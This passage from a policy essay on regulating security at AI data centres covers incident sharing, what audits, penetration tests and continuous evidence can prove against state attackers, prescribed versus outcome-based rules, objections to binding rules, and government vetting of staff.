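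The remaining recommendation is that companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. IAPS cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company didn't report to the authorities because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. A company is badly placed to make that judgement alone, because intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence about who is behind an attack.

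Progress on sharing depends on Congress because the law that protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack expires on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the defence bill the House passed would extend it to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. A House Armed Services subcommittee text would add a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

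### What a check can prove against a state

Suppose a rule requires an operator to block outside connections to all 10,000 of its baseboard management controllers, the small computers that can change a server's firmware.

Self-attestation means that an executive signs a statement that the operator has met the requirements. The signature proves only that someone has taken responsibility, but it can have legal force. In 2025 Raytheon and the new owner of one of its former businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle US government allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cyber security terms in its contracts. A whistleblower's lawsuit led to the settlement, which suggests that protecting whistleblowers is a cheap way to make attestations more honest. Executives can also be wrong in good faith, so an honest statement still needs checking against evidence. Some federal agencies told the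 US Government Accountability Office that they used automated tools to monitor their data centres, but their documents didn't always support this.

An auditor reads the network plans, interviews staff and checks a sample of the controllers. If 5 percent of the 10,000 controllers have the wrong settings, a random sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one controller is wrong, the chance is 1 percent. As with sampling delivered chips, an audit will probably catch general carelessness but miss the single gap that a patient state attacker needs. The operator can avoid this problem by having software check every controller and having the auditor test the software.

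In a penetration test, hired experts attack the site. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the site is secure. If three independent attempts fail, the chance of success on each could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers also have far fewer resources than the attackers they stand in for. A ten-person test lasting six weeks takes 60 person-weeks, while an operation at the fifth level of RAND's scale, with 1,000 specialists working for three years, takes about 150,000.

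Testers can make up some of the difference by starting with advantages that a state would probably obtain, such as an administrator's password or a compromised server. The test is then useful for measuring how long the defenders take to notice and how far the testers get. Mitch and colleagues suggest using teams from the NSA or CISA, which already test defence contractors for free. Nuclear regulators run a physical version of this kind of test. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to stage mock attacks on power plants at least every three years, with a trained team trying to reach vital equipment.

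Continuous evidence consists of records that machines produce all the time, such as scan results, firmware fingerprints and logs of who opened which file. It can reveal a lapse within hours instead of at the next yearly audit, but its value depends on the tools. Independent researchers found that some scanners for payment card security missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

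A state that controls the computer compiling the evidence can make it report no problems. Signed attestation from the chips is harder to fake, but the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers faked it with physical access to a server. An operator can send the regulator a fingerprint of its logs every hour, which would expose later changes to old entries but not entries that were false from the start.

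Together, these methods can show that the required controls were working on a given day and how long a strong intruder would probably need to get past them. They cannot prove that no leading state has access to the network. Audit reports list weaknesses that an attacker could use, so auditors should read the evidence on site and leave the detailed findings there.

### Prescribed controls and tested outcomes

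A rule can prescribe a control, such as two encryptors from different suppliers, or set an outcome and let the company choose the method. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed US rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left little doubt. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid. For example, a fence requirement makes little sense for a university laboratory that stores dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus, where locks and guards on that building would protect the chemicals better.

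Outcomes suit a field where the hardware changes every year, but a company can interpret a vague one generously. As an example for AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prevent skilled state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. Nobody can test that in advance, and a developer that fails may never find out. A regulator should choose outcomes that an inspector can measure, such as these:

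- An accelerator with unapproved firmware can't join the weight enclave.
- A test team that controls every server in the enclave would need at least a year to send out a full copy of the weights.
- The defenders notice a planted intruder within a fixed number of hours.

Even these depend on assumptions, such as how far a thief can compress the weights, which the regulator would have to fix itself.

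Mitch and colleagues found that many schemes mix prescribed controls with measured outcomes. That is sensible for AI too. Controls that every site needs, such as multi-factor authentication and encrypted disks, can be prescribed, while measured outcomes suit areas where designs differ. For AI, they propose a prescribed baseline roughly equal to RAND's SL3 and outcome requirements for defence against states. The outcome part needs expert reviewers, who may disagree about whether a plan is good enough.

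### Objections to binding rules

Compliance can turn into box-ticking. One expert whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed warned that companies may finish the list of requirements and assume they are secure. Self-assessment has led to a worse problem in health care and defence, where many organisations had not done even the basic things on the list. Surprise penetration tests are a better answer to box-ticking than a shorter list, since a company can't pass them with paperwork.

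Delay is a more expensive problem. A House-passed measure would ban certain foreign-made components from commercial data centres on military land. The Army warned that the ban could jeopardise more than $1.3 billion of private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The American Security Project argues that overlapping regulations already slow construction and leave fewer companies in the market. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to weigh the security benefit against any slowdown in AI development.

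IAPS replies that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. That is true of walls and cable routes, but projects could still be delayed waiting for approval. A two-month wait for an inspector would cost the 600 MW campus about $860 million in lost accelerator time, probably far more than the security controls themselves. A regulator should approve designs before construction and inspect halls as workers finish them, and it needs enough staff to do both. One federal baseline that other agencies accept would also remove duplicate checks.

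Newman argues in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* that technology changes too quickly for regulations to specify design methods, and that officials should instead cite standards that industry experts write by consensus and keep up to date. This would only partly solve the problem, because a US federal regulation that cites an outside standard adopts one particular edition, and the agency must act again to adopt the next. The industry would also be writing its own rules, as it does for the grid, where a single revision took about a decade. Requirements based on measurable outcomes go out of date more slowly. For example, a requirement that copying the weights take at least a year still applies when the chips change.

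Some of the best controls may have to stay secret, and then the public can't debate them. An operator wouldn't want to publish its exact alarm thresholds, and the government's knowledge of foreign spying methods is classified. The nuclear industry has a workable compromise, in which the NRC publishes a general description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat but withholds details such as their exact weapons. An AI regulator could likewise publish the required outcomes and the list of controls, and share test results and threat details only with cleared officials, congressional committees and outside reviewers. Secrecy would still disadvantage foreign and smaller developers if their staff couldn't get clearances, so a rule should never punish a company for breaking a requirement it couldn't read.

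Staff vetting is the control a private company is least able to carry out alone, because it can't search intelligence files. Congress has partly addressed this problem in other industries. It lets nuclear operators send employees' fingerprints to the FBI, and chemical plants could have workers screened against the terrorist watchlist until their programme lapsed. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving AI developers more access to government vetting. The clearest way to do this would be a law that also limits what the government may tell an employer and gives people who lose their jobs a right of appeal. Government checks can fail too. Edward Snowden held a top secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files, so a rule should combine vetting with two-person approval.
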